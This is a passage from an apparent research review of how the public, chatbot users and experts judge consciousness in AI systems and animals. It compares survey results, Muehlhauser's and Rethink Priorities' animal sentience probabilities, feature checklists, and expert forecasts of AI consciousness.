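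The largest increase came when the AI system had gradually developed from a human, keeping the person's memories and other psychological traits. Speech is unlikely to explain this, because the other imagined systems also spoke like people. Participants apparently cared where the mind had come from. They could defend this by arguing that a system that began as a conscious person is more likely to have kept whatever made that person conscious.

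These experiments count against the claim that human-like language always leads to high estimates, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that it raises an estimate from wherever it starts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% probability that a chatbot is conscious. They then read a moving reply and judge that a conscious chatbot would be five times as likely to produce it as one that isn't conscious. Their estimate rises to about 5%, which is still low. But if the chatbot would have produced the reply whether or not it was conscious, the estimate should have stayed at 1%.

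The experiments may also understate the influence of language, because participants read a description of Emma's conversation instead of having one. Caviola notes that people are poor at predicting their emotional reactions. The averages also conceal disagreement. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports that many participants rated the more advanced systems very low while others rated them very high. An average of 15 could come from 100 people who all answer 15, or from 85 who answer 0 and 15 who are completely convinced and answer 100.

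### Intelligence without feeling

In 2007, the psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. Experience, the dimension closer to sentience, is the capacity to feel, including pain, hunger and fear. Participants in their study rated a social robot about as capable of experience as a dead person, according to Caviola. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests that this is because people build machines to compute and plan, so agency fits their idea of a machine, but they regard the ability to feel as a defining feature of humanity.

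*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found the same split in how 410 US adults rated ChatGPT in the summer of 2024. On scales from 1 to 100, participants gave it an average of 59 for ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and 12 for ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. Their ratings of whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences were linked much more strongly to their ratings of experience than to those of intelligence.

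Conversation may be mainly a cue to agency. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites several studies indicating that infants use the ability to converse to decide what is an agent. In one, infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which answered with beeps. If adults do the same, a chatbot's fluency could persuade them that it is intelligent without persuading them that it feels anything. Its talk about its own emotions would then have to persuade them that it feels, which would fit Kang and colleagues' results.

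The two dimensions can explain why displays of knowledge failed to make passages seem more conscious, but not why they made passages seem less conscious. Comșa finds the decrease surprising because existing models of anthropomorphism treat competence as part of what makes something seem human. Comșa suggests that the chatbot's intelligence may have been so great, or so alien, that it seemed less human. Another possibility is that a passage full of facts reads like a reference book and reminds people that a machine wrote it. Neither explanation would justify a lower credence that the model is conscious. Training on a vast amount of text accounts for the model's knowledge whether or not the model feels anything, so displays of knowledge should not change the credence in either direction.

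Cleverness seems to raise estimates of sentience more for animals than for machines, judging by the high ratings that conservation workers gave ravens and octopuses. A judge could defend this difference because intelligence and feeling may have evolved together in the same nervous systems in animals, whereas engineers can build a system to solve problems without trying to give it feelings. But this argument is about how the abilities arose, so judges who rely on it should apply it equally to clever and less clever machines.

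### People who use chatbots

In Kang and colleagues' survey, more frequent chatbot users thought the AI system was more likely to be conscious (a correlation of 0.31), as did people who reported knowing more about language models (0.34). Regular users might come to feel that they know a chatbot, though they might also become harder to impress as they notice its mistakes.

Colombatto and colleagues found no significant link between ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness and how often people used such chatbots. Ratings were about 4.5 points higher for each step on an eight-step scale of how often people used companion apps such as Replika, from never to more than once a day. These apps emphasise emotional expression, and *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that they may seem slightly more capable of experience than other language models.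 Users might carry that impression over to ChatGPT. But people who already see minds in machines may be more likely to download a companion app. Loneliness could also lead someone both to use the app and to see a mind in it, as Epley and colleagues' theory would predict.

Colombatto and colleagues also cite a study in which seeing as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to attribute more mental capacities to it. Yet the average rating of ChatGPT's consciousness fell from 25.6 in July 2023 to 21.5 in August 2024, and the share of people who gave it the lowest possible rating grew from 33% to 43%. If the effect of seeing its answers lasted and added up, ratings should have risen as chatbots spread. The researchers suspect that differences between the two samples explain the fall, so it is weak evidence that familiarity makes people more sceptical.

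It is also unclear what people mean when they call a chatbot conscious. Peters lists ten attitudes that this claim could express. A Replika user might be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters, or showing loyalty to other users. A survey respondent might give the answer that seems expected. Someone else might treat chatbots as conscious only as a precaution, and others sincerely believe they are conscious.

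Behaviour is also hard to interpret. In Allen and Caviola's game, participants would have earned the most by harming the AI system in all 3 rounds, but on average they harmed it in about 1.8. Few thought it could suffer much, and many said that harming it was "just wrong" or reflected bad character. Researchers who took this restraint as a sign of belief in AI sentience would overestimate how many people hold that belief.

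In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) replaced human participants with language models, which played users with different characteristics and chatted with AI assistants. Nine of the 13 characteristics raised the simulated users' attribution of a mind to the assistant on average, while the assistant's social style barely affected it. If real users respond similarly, whether someone sees a mind in a chatbot depends more on the person than on the chatbot's social style. But the results depended on which model played the user, so some may reflect the models rather than the people they were imitating.

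Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, give another reason to be cautious about simulated judges. They had nine current models rate the 99 passages from the South Korean survey, 30 times each, and compared the results with seven groups of human participants who had weighted the features differently. Of the 270 sets of ratings, 268 most closely matched the same human group, which gave strong weight to self-reflection. A panel of simulated judges would therefore miss most of the disagreement among real ones. Specialists who ask a chatbot to help them assess another AI system may also get an answer that weights self-reflective language heavily, though Kang and Kim tested only ratings of passages and film characters.

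### Over-attribution to AI and under-attribution to animals

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people have a "double bias": they attribute too little consciousness to animals and too much to language models. The proposed cause is a "gate effect", in which people first look for signs of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reporting, reasoning and controlling action. A chatbot that writes reflectively about itself shows such signs, so people go on to credit it with feelings. An octopus nursing a wound says nothing, so people discount the evidence from its behaviour and nerves.

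Experiments by Leach and colleagues support the claim about animals. In them, people gave too little weight to hints that pigs have mental capacities. The claim about chatbots is harder to assess, partly because the studies asked different questions.

| Participants | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 123 South Korean adults (Kang and colleagues) | Likelihood that the AI system is conscious, 1 to 5 | Average 3.3 |
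| 410 US adults (Colombatto and colleagues) | Whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly) | Average 21.5, median 6 |
| The same 410 adults | ChatGPT's capacity for feelings such as fear and pleasure, 1 to 100 | Average 12 |
| Players of Allen and Caviola's game (Caviola) | GPT-4's capacity to suffer, 0 to 100 | Average 9.5 before, 15.1 after |

Only the South Korean average is above the middle of its scale. Those participants answered after reading all 99 passages, including some that expressed the model's supposed emotions, which may have raised their ratings. In the United States, most ratings were low, although Comșa cites a survey in which about 20% of adults said that sentient AI already exists.

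Even an average rating as low as 12 for ChatGPT's feelings is an overestimate if ChatGPT feels nothing. But none of these studies could measure the error, because they had no standard like Leach and colleagues' hints. The case that people attribute too much consciousness to chatbots rests mainly on comparing the public with experts. According to Peters, most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, but the comparison shows that the public overestimates only if those experts are right.

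The gate effect does not easily explain how participants rated Emma. Emma converses exactly like a person, so the gate should be wide open, yet most participants attributed more sentience to an ant, which cannot speak. People may first consider what kind of thing they are judging, and only then what it says or does. Reflective language could raise a machine's rating within the low range that most people allow for machines, just as a reputation for cleverness raises an octopus's rating within the higher range they allow for animals. This would explain how people can be moved by a chatbot's words and still rank it below an insect.

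### From users to experts

Caviola gives reasons to expect language to influence experts less than the public. Experts know more about how the systems work and are more likely to allow for imitation, which Birch calls the gaming problem. But they probably have many of the same first impressions as the public. The less they can learn from science about AI sentience, the more they may have to rely on those impressions.

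Technical knowledge does not guarantee resistance to the impression that a fluent AI is conscious. In 2022, the engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine, who worked at Google, released transcripts in which the model described being aware of its existence and feeling happy or sad at times. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that few if any experts agreed. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in a 2026 opinion article that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious. Such cases attract attention because they are unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often fluent language persuades experts.

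It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Lemoine knew about AI systems and Dawkins about evolution, but neither field establishes what consciousness requires. A consciousness researcher may know the theories well but have only a general idea of how a language model works. Any of them could rely on the chatbot's words to judge the part of the question outside their training.

The positive correlation between knowledge of language models and belief in AI consciousness also may not hold among specialists. Kang and colleagues surveyed members of the public, who rated their own knowledge at a median of 8 out of 18. Zipple and colleagues surveyed specialists, many of whom said that language had influenced their answers, but those answers were about humans and other animals.

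Self-reflective and emotional text therefore probably also gives specialists a stronger first impression of consciousness than factual text does. How much this affects their credences is unknown, because they may correct for it, possibly too much. A specialist who has learned to distrust everything a chatbot writes about itself might also dismiss evidence that should be judged separately, such as findings about how the system processes information.

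## Animal sentience probabilities compared with feature scores

Two published sets of sentience probabilities cover enough animals to compare with feature scores. Luke Muehlhauser produced one in 2017, and members of Rethink Priorities' invertebrate team produced the other in 2019. Their figures are true credences, unlike most of the survey answers about animals. But all of these people were generalists who had spent months reading the scientific literature, and they said they were not experts. Their figures show how careful readers turn evidence into probabilities, but are only a weak guide to what specialists would say.

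### Muehlhauser's probabilities and four inputs

Muehlhauser wanted to know which animals merit moral concern and used phenomenal consciousness as the criterion. He gave most animals two different probabilities, a lower one for consciousness as he had defined it with human examples, and a higher one for any consciousness he would care about morally, which he suspected was a slightly broader category.

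On reflection, he identified four influences on his figures: evolutionary distance from humans, likeness to human brain anatomy, sophistication of behaviour, and processing power, for which he used neuron counts. Most of the neuron counts are rough guesses.

| Animal | Probability (broader category) | Millions of years since shared ancestor | Likeness of brain | Sophistication of behaviour | Neurons |
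|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 85% (90%) | 7 | high | high | 28 billion |
| Cow | 75% (80%) | 97 | moderate to high | low | 10 billion |
| Chicken | 70% (80%) | 312 | low to moderate | low | 221 million |
| Rainbow trout | 60% (70%) | 453 | low | low | 12 million |
| Fruit fly | 10% (25%) | 797 | very low | very low | 120,000 |
| Gazami crab | 7% (20%) | 797 | very low | very low | 100,000 |

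Muehlhauser defends the use of evolutionary distance and brain anatomy by arguing that, other things being equal, animals that resemble humans, especially in their brains, are more likely to be conscious. He reasons this way because he knows little about consciousness except that humans have it and that it depends on information processing in their brains.

He counted sophisticated behaviour as evidence for two reasons. First, consciousness in humans seems to accompany activities such as long-term planning, and he knew of no case of anyone planning that way unconsciously. Second, an animal with complex behaviour would qualify as conscious under more theories of consciousness than one with simple behaviour. He included the number of neurons because a brain with more of them probably performs a greater variety of computations, some of which might be conscious. He considered all four inputs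 very weak evidence.

Using both evolutionary distance and brain anatomy risks double counting, since close relatives tend to have similar brains. Muehlhauser arrived at his probabilities by intuition rather than with a formula, then looked for the reasons behind them, and adjusted them a little after filling in the table. Nobody can therefore calculate from his figures how much each input contributed.

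In the table, evolutionary distance grows by about 357 million years from the cow to the trout and the neuron count falls roughly 800-fold, but the probability drops by only 15 points. From the trout to the fruit fly, distance grows by a similar 343 million years and the neuron count falls 100-fold, yet the probability drops by 50 points. Sophistication of behaviour is the only input that is the same for the cow and the trout but lower for the fly. It may have counted for a great deal, or Muehlhauser may have had an intuition about small invertebrates that his four inputs don't capture. A threshold could also explain the drop, as he mentions that consciousness might require a minimum amount of a certain kind of computation.

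Muehlhauser did not think he had drawn a sharp line between fish and invertebrates. He had hoped to find a good reason to draw one somewhere, such as between animals with and without a cortex, but gave up. He also found little reason to think that chickens are much more likely to be conscious than fish. This finding was largely why Open Philanthropy began looking into grants for fish welfare.

He suspected that his intuitions responded to things he would not accept as evidence, such as a human-like face. In one video, a crab looked "nonchalant" to him as it tore off its own claw. His first thought was that it could not be conscious, or it would be writhing in agony. Then he considered that this might be what a crab in agony looks like. His estimate for crabs is slightly lower than for flies, although the inputs are almost the same. There is no evidence that this impression caused the difference.

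Muehlhauser called his probabilities "made-up" and had little reason to think that, for example, claims he made with 70% confidence would prove true about 70% of the time. He also trusted published studies less than most scientists do, which pulled his figures towards 50% and helps explain why even chimpanzees got only 85%. He guessed that most specialists would find his figures too low for mammals, and probably for all the other animals except the fly and the crab. He thought this was partly because people who doubt that many animals are conscious rarely make a career of studying animal consciousness.

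### The 2019 opinions

Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues published their opinions in 2019, and the four of them treated the same evidence very differently. Davis gave very wide ranges for the probability of sentience: 30% to 90% for octopuses, 5% to 60% for crabs and 2% to 50% for honeybees. He thought the order of the animals was probably more informative than his best guess for any one of them, and he warned that putting those guesses straight into a cost-effectiveness calculation was "probably foolhardy".

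Hurford came to think that many invertebrates were much more likely to be conscious than he had supposed. He struggled to name anything sophisticated that cows and chickens do and honeybees don't. He remained doubtful, partly because the studies might be biased towards startling results and a future theory of consciousness might make behaviour less relevant. He also listed intuitions from evolutionary distance, which presumably made his figures for invertebrates lower than the features alone would have made them, but he did not say by how much.

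Hurford raised his probability that fruit flies are sentient from 10% to 30%, which multiplied the odds by almost four. The change was due partly to the features and partly to another year he had spent thinking about what consciousness is for.

Waldhorn placed octopuses in the highest category, "very probably yes". To qualify, an animal had to meet a series of criteria, most of them about nerves and behaviour, but one of them was some agreement among prominent scientists and philosophers that the animal may be conscious. Waldhorn supported the octopus's placement by citing European law and the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, a statement by a group of scientists. If prominent scientists underestimate sentience in animals that seem unlike humans, Waldhorn's categories would partly reproduce that error.

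Schukraft gave no probabilities. He objected that the 53 features were not equally important and that nobody had a clear method for weighing them. He also doubted that a figure for fruit flies would much help someone making decisions about insects in general, and he feared that publishing speculative numbers would make biologists less willing to work with the organisation. He did offer a rough order, in which octopuses, squid and cuttlefish were clearly the best candidates among invertebrates. He also considered the evidence much stronger for social insects and decapods, the group that includes crabs and shrimp, than for earthworms and jellyfish.

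An informal survey by Vallinder and Stafforini comes closer to expert elicitation. In about 2015, they contacted around 25 specialists in pain perception and related fields, and 13 replied. Of these, 11 (85%) thought there was at least a 1% chance that insects are sentient, and 10 (77%) put the chance at 20% or more. Muehlhauser's 10% for fruit flies is lower than the credence those 10 gave for insects, although he had not expected specialists to find it too low. But the survey was tiny, about half the people contacted didn't reply, and the question was about insects in general.

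### Two lists of features

The Rethink Priorities team had collected its evidence in a database, which Schukraft, in *A Useful Empirical Resource*, describes. The 53 features fall into eight groups:

- anatomy
- reactions to harmful stimuli
- learning
- cognitive sophistication
- trade-offs between competing motives
- moods
- responses to drugs
- navigation

The 18 groups of organisms include cows and chickens, which most people consider conscious, and plants and microbes, which most people don't. For each organism and feature, reviewers decided whether there was enough evidence to make a judgement and, if so, chose a rating from "likely no" to "likely yes". They also recorded which features can operate unconsciously in humans, because these are weaker evidence of consciousness in other animals.

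Schukraft's team wanted to improve on a well-known table that Sneddon and colleagues published in 2014, which covered 17 features in seven very broad taxa. Sneddon and colleagues marked a feature as present in a taxon if at least one species had it. Schukraft points out that 17 insect species with a different feature each could therefore fill the insect column, even if no insect had more than one. His team used the same rule, but mostly applied it to narrower groups.

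Schukraft warns against treating the share of features an animal has as its probability of sentience, because the choice of features partly reflects the researchers' interests. The researchers also left out features that invertebrates obviously couldn't have, such as the ability to tell scientists about their experiences.

Rethink Priorities reported positive evidence in fruit flies for 71.4% of the features, which corresponds to 35 out of 49. The four features left out of the 49 are probably quantities, such as neuron count and lifespan, which an animal can't simply have or lack.

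The eight criteria of Birch and colleagues are more narrowly about pain and came out of a legal question. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 originally defined "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, according to LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023). That would have excluded every invertebrate. The government commissioned Birch and colleagues to review the evidence on decapods and on cephalopods. Their criteria, in simplified form, are:

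- The animal has nociceptors.
- It has brain regions that integrate information from different sources.
- Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
- Painkillers or anaesthetics change its responses to harmful stimuli.
- It weighs avoiding harm against getting a reward.
- It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
- It learns by association in ways that go beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
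- It seeks out or values painkillers when it is injured.

Birch and colleagues had high or very high confidence that octopuses meet seven of the criteria and that true crabs meet five. The Act now covers decapods and cephalopods. In 2022, Gibbons and colleagues applied the same criteria to insects. Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six, and adult bees, wasps and ants met three or four.

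### Where credences and feature scores disagree

The table shows the credences beside both feature scores. It gives the lower of Muehlhauser's two probabilities. A dash means the source gave no figure. The criteria figures for insects apply to each insect's whole order.

| Animal | Muehlhauser | Davis | Waldhorn | Share of features present | Criteria met, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | – | 30–90% | very probably yes | 63% | 7 |
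| Honeybees | – | 2–50% | probably yes | 63% | 3 or 4 |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 5–50% | probably yes | 71% | 6 |
| Crabs | 7% | 5–60% | probably yes | 57% | 5 |
| Ants | – | 2–50% | possibly yes | 50% | 3 or 4 |
| Cockroaches | – | 2–50% | possibly yes | 43% | 6 |
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | – | below 1% | probably no | 41% | – |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | – | – | – | – |

The columns use different scales, so it makes sense to compare how they rank the animals, but not to subtract one column from another. If a fruit fly has 71% of the features and a credence of 10%, the 61-point difference does not measure bias.

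Even comparing how the two measures rank the animals requires care, because the people who gave the 2019 opinions had helped to compile the features. If their credences rise and fall with the feature scores, the agreement doesn't independently confirm either measure. A disagreement is more informative, because it means that the judges used something besides the total score. They may have given some features more weight, considered evidence missing from the list, or started from different credences.

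The invertebrates in this table are all equally distant from humans in evolutionary terms, so evolutionary distance cannot explain disagreements among them. It could explain only a difference between the trout and the rest.

#### Octopuses and honeybees

Octopuses and honeybees have almost exactly the same share of features, but Davis's range is far higher for octopuses, and Waldhorn put them in a higher category. A judge could defend this by pointing to the evidence on pain. Researchers have found nociceptors in octopuses, but when Rethink Priorities did its review, nobody knew whether honeybees have them.

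Injured honeybees also showed no greater preference for food containing morphine. They ate more, perhaps because fighting infection takes energy. In an earlier experiment, morphine seemed to reduce honeybees' reactions to electric shocks, so the evidence on painkillers is mixed. The eight criteria, which focus on pain, put octopuses well ahead, as Davis and Waldhorn did.

Octopuses also have more neurons than any other known invertebrate and were the only invertebrates in which the team found play. In one experiment, octopuses were given Lego bricks on several days, and most began repeatedly pushing them away and pulling them back. Such differences could explain the gap between the credences without bias, though the octopus's reputation may have added to it.

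#### Honeybees and cockroaches

The two lists rank honeybees and cockroaches in opposite order. Honeybees have 63% of the features and cockroaches 43%, but cockroaches meet six of the eight criteria and honeybees only three or four. This is partly because the longer list includes many cognitive skills, such as the honeybees' dance. In one experiment, honeybees could opt out of a visual test in which wrong answers were punished. They opted out more often when the test was hard, and this raised their success rate, as if they could tell when they were unsure.

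Some of the evidence on cockroaches is more directly about pain. For instance, cockroaches given morphine will stay longer in a hot chamber. Gibbons and colleagues could also draw on three more years of research, and they looked at the whole order that cockroaches belong to, including termites.

Waldhorn placed honeybees one category above cockroaches, and the conservation workers in Yakhlef and colleagues' survey also rated honeybees higher. The honeybee's intelligence may explain both judgements. Someone who thinks intelligence is weak evidence of the capacity to suffer would have no obvious reason to rate honeybees higher, and Davis gave the two insects the same range.

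#### Cockroaches and worms

*C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, has 41% of the features, about one fewer than the cockroach. Yet Waldhorn placed it two categories below the cockroach, and Davis gave it a less than 1% probability of sentience.

The kind of feature matters. The worm has nociceptors and moves away from heat, but its escape is highly stereotyped, and some of its features can occur unconsciously in humans. Cockroaches can learn rules that depend on context. In one experiment, they learned that vanilla signalled water and peppermint signalled salt water in the light, and the reverse in the dark.

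Davis largely disregarded simple conditioned learning after finding that nearly everything the team studied could learn this way, including single-celled organisms. In this case, the credences are probably a better guide than the feature score, which counts a reflex and a complex skill equally. A feature score is therefore not a neutral standard for measuring bias in credences.

#### Fruit flies and crabs

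Fruit flies rank above crabs on both lists. Muehlhauser also rated flies marginally higher, but Davis gave crabs a slightly higher range and Waldhorn put the two in the same category.

The flies' lead on the longer list is weak evidence about sentience, because scientists have studied them so heavily. The team found no evidence on 20% of the features for fruit flies, compared with 37% for crabs. For both animals, at least 90% of the evidence it did find was positive.

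The experiments are similar in kind. Flies normally avoid a smell that comes before an electric shock, but they approach one that comes just after it, as if it signalled relief. They also put up with shocks to reach a cue they associate with alcohol. Waldhorn cited a 2019 study suggesting that flies feel pain long after an injury has healed.

Researchers placed 90 shore crabs one at a time in a brightly lit arena with two dark shelters. Half of the crabs received a shock in the first shelter they chose. Most of these crabs went back to the same shelter and received another shock. After that they tended to avoid it, even though the researchers gave no shocks in the next eight trials. Crabs usually avoid bright light, and in a similar study they were more likely to leave a shelter after a shock if the light outside was dim. This suggests the crabs were weighing the shock against the light.

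On this evidence, it seems reasonable to give flies and crabs similar credences, as all three judges did. Muehlhauser's very low credences are harder to explain. He rated the sophistication of both animals' behaviour "very low", while the team found contextual learning and trade-offs in both. But he called his ratings quick and non-expert, and the team did its review after he had published them.

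#### Trout and the invertebrates

The widest gap in the table is between Muehlhauser's 60% for trout and his 7% to 10% for crabs and flies. This comparison could best show whether evolutionary closeness influenced his estimates, because trout, as vertebrates, are much more closely related to humans. But neither list includes feature scores for trout, so these figures can't show whether the gap is larger than the features would justify.

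Going by the evidence that Browning and Birch reviewed, trout seem to meet the four criteria about the nervous system. Rubbing an injured lip might also count as tending a wound, which would bring the total to five, the same as crabs and one fewer than flies. A proper review might find that trout meet more criteria, but this rough count doesn't obviously explain a gap of 50 points.

Muehlhauser could reply that trout have about 100 times as many neurons and a brain more like ours, and that neither is among the eight criteria. He could also point to common descent, but that argument would have to justify raising the probability from 10% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 13.5.

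### A fish probability borrowed from crabs

Rethink Priorities later published a probability for fish that seems to fill this gap. Its 2023 *Welfare Range Estimates* compared how intense the pleasures and pains of 11 farmed species, including salmon and carp, can be with those of humans. To allow for the chance that an animal feels nothing, the researchers also needed a probability of sentience for each species. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the organisation calculated these probabilities.

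Duffy first converted the 2019 opinions into starting probabilities. Davis's and Hurford's numbers needed little conversion (Hurford appears under a later surname, Wildeford). Duffy also assigned numbers to Waldhorn's categories, so that "probably yes", for example, became 65% to 90%, although Waldhorn had deliberately avoided numbers for invertebrates. Duffy weighted all three opinions equally. For fruit flies, the median of the resulting distribution was 31%, almost identical to Hurford's 30%. The median tends to be close to the middle opinion when the three are that far apart.

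Next, Duffy simulated each animal's features 10,000 times. In each run, a feature rated "likely yes" had a 75% to 100% chance of being present, and a feature rated "unknown" had no chance. Duffy then compared the animal's feature total with the total for processes that sometimes operate unconsciously in humans. A higher total raised the animal's probability of sentience, and a lower total reduced it.

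To keep the adjustment small, Duffy raised the ratio of the two totals to the power of a quarter. An animal with twice the total of the unconscious processes would get a factor of 1.19, and one with 16 times the total would get a factor of 2. Duffy calls this exponent somewhat arbitrary and says a half or a sixth would have been equally justified.

This method needs a starting probability, and nobody had given one for salmon or carp in 2019. Duffy used the crabs' distribution for both fish, reasoning that the animals were similar. Adjusting for features raised the median from about 31% to about 33% for both fish, and the mean from 43% to 45%. The 5th to 95th percentile range was 8% to 91%, which shows how widely the three original judges disagreed.

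The 33% is therefore essentially three non-experts' opinion of crabs, plus a point or two for the features of fish, rather than an expert estimate of fish sentience. It also conflicts with the same organisation's earlier view of fish. The 2019 project concentrated on invertebrates and gave no figure for fish, partly because, as Schukraft wrote, the team was already "reasonably confident" that most fish feel pain and pleasure.

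The estimate for salmon depended far more on which animal the starting probability came from than on the evidence about features. The table shows roughly what the estimate would have been with other starting probabilities, assuming the features raised each one by the same amount, about 5%.

| Starting probability for salmon | Median before features | Median after features |
|---|---|---|
| Crabs, as Duffy did | 31% | 33% |
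| Muehlhauser's figure for trout | 60% | about 63% |
| Octopuses | 73% | about 77% |
| Chickens | 82% | about 86% |

Salmon are much more closely related to chickens than to crabs, so a choice based on evolutionary closeness would have used the chicken's figure for salmon. This case therefore doesn't show a bias towards animals more like humans. If anything, the method removed an advantage that salmon would normally get from being vertebrates.

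Octopuses ended with a 78% probability of sentience, more than twice the figure for salmon. Nearly all of the difference came from the starting probabilities. The features raised the octopus median by about 6% of its starting value, compared with 5% for salmon.

The method also counts some evidence twice, because the 2019 opinions already took most of the features into account. It penalises animals that few people have studied, because it gives untested features no chance of being present. This may especially affect evidence about feelings, since Rethink Priorities found that many of the least-studied traits were affective. Duffy acknowledges that the method is biased against under-studied animals and that the results reflect uncertainty within the method but not about the method itself.

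The borrowed figure also affected the main results, because Rethink Priorities multiplied each animal's estimated capacity for pleasure and pain by its probability of sentience. Even with no new findings about fish, replacing 33% with 63% would have nearly doubled the adjusted figure for salmon.

Duffy also used the crabs' starting distribution for shrimp, because the sentience project had not studied shrimp. In a discussion of *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point*, one commenter quotes a 40% probability for shrimp from a book by Bob Fischer, who led the welfare comparison. The commenter then compares shrimp sentience with the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election, but doesn't mention where the probability came from. Schukraft had worried in 2019 that such numbers would spread without their caveats. Muehlhauser's estimate for rainbow trout is the only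 probability among these figures that anyone reached by thinking about fish.

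## Expert probabilities for AI compared with an indicator model

Experts have given far more probability estimates for sentience in AI systems than in animals. Two surveys, from 2024 and 2025, collected estimates for AI from several hundred AI researchers and a few dozen philosophers, forecasters and other specialists. Both asked about subjective experience, which matches the broad sense of sentience because it includes perceiving as well as feeling.

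The respondents answered up to three questions: whether a conscious system already exists, whether one will exist by a given date, and whether one is possible. Only the first is like asking whether fish can feel, because both concern things that already exist and that researchers can examine.

### Existing, future and possible systems

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* describes a May 2024 survey of 582 people who had published in leading AI venues and 825 US adults. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports answers from 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The other 4 claimed no specific expertise. The table gives medians, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

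| Respondents | A conscious system exists now | One will exist later | One is possible in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | 1% | 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 | – |
| US adults, 2024 | 5% | 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 | – |
| Caviola and Saad's participants, 2025 | 4.5% (by 2025) | 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 65% by 2100 | 90% |

Someone can be almost certain both that a computer could be conscious in principle and that no existing computer is. A newspaper that reported a 90% expert probability of conscious machines would be quoting the figure in the last column, which is 20 times what the same people gave for 2025.

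The two surveys also covered different systems. Caviola and Saad's "digital minds" include brain simulations, which are computer models that copy the workings of a brain. But they told participants to consider only systems that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. This excludes a chatbot with faint or limited experiences, so participants may have given lower estimates than if they had been asked about any conscious system.

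Experts disagreed more than the medians show. At least half of the AI researchers who gave a probability for existing systems put it at 1% or less, but the average was 12.5%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. Most participants reported some connection to communities that do, such as effective altruism or AI safety. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which gives some idea of opinion outside those communities, 82% of philosophers at least leaned against consciousness in the AI systems of the time. According to Caviola and Saad, only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, though no other view had more support. Philosophers who reject functionalism can still think conscious computers are possible, but a group with a median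 of 90% is probably more confident of this than philosophers of mind in general.

Individual experts have taken positions across the whole range. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites David Chalmers, who in 2023 argued for a credence of about 25% that AI would be conscious within a decade, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2025 that AI systems already are. In *Unconscious by default* (December 2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming writes that otherwise excellent colleagues are still making sweeping statements in both directions. He finds these statements dubious and suspects that they are shorthand for moral attitudes, such as gloom about the future or scorn for technology companies. If so, they are a poor guide to the probabilities the speakers would give if asked.

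### Signs of likeness in experts' answers

Neither survey included an experiment on whether fluent language, familiarity with chatbots or the material a system is made from changes an expert's credence. Some of the researchers' comparisons are still relevant.

Caviola and Saad came closest to testing the effect of likeness when they asked participants about different types of computer system. The median probability that some brain simulations could in principle have subjective experiences was 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems, the category that includes chatbots. Since both run on computers, a preference for living tissue cannot explain the gap. The obvious difference is that a simulation copies a brain. One participant described judging such cases by likeness, writing "I make use of the similarity to structures I know have mental life," but added that the space of all possible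 minds is very large.

There is a good argument for treating brain simulations and machine learning systems differently. Nobody knows which of the brain's processes produce consciousness, but a sufficiently detailed copy should include them, whereas a system built on other principles might not. However, the question was about what is possible in principle, and at least one participant pointed out that machine learning systems can in principle approximate any computation, including those of a simulated brain. Anyone who accepts this and thinks that consciousness depends only on computation has no reason to give machine learning a lower probability. Some respondents who did so may reject that view of consciousness, and others may have been picturing existing chatbots.

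One participant's comment suggests that people's estimates can depend on the example they have in mind. After reading the question about types, this participant began to revise an earlier answer about whether digital minds are possible at all. That answer had perhaps been closer to their probability for machine learning systems, and thinking about brain simulations gave them a reason to raise it.

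Other comments concerned language and familiarity. One was that people's tendency to anthropomorphise language models may make conscious AI seem closer than it is. Another was that the work of "model whisperers", people who are exceptionally good at communicating with AI models, suggests that current systems are conscious. A third was that people have grown used to gradual progress and now dismiss systems they might have regarded as conscious if those systems had suddenly appeared five or ten years earlier. These comments show that experts have thought about such cues, but they do not show how much the cues affect the experts' estimates.

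#### Differences between professions

The participants' answers also varied with their field. The table shows the median probability that digital minds will exist by 2040.

| Group | Number of people | Median for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy specialists | 18 | 50% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 35% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% |
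| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% |

People who work with AI every day might give higher figures because they are used to systems that talk like people, because they expect faster technical progress, or because they chose the field already believing that conscious AI was coming. The groups are small, and a forecast for 2040 depends on much more than views about consciousness.

In the larger survey, AI researchers gave a lower median estimate than the public for existing systems, and the two groups' forecasts as a whole did not differ significantly. These results do not suggest that working on AI makes people more likely to see consciousness in it. Surveys of chatbot users also found no consistent link between familiarity and belief in AI consciousness.

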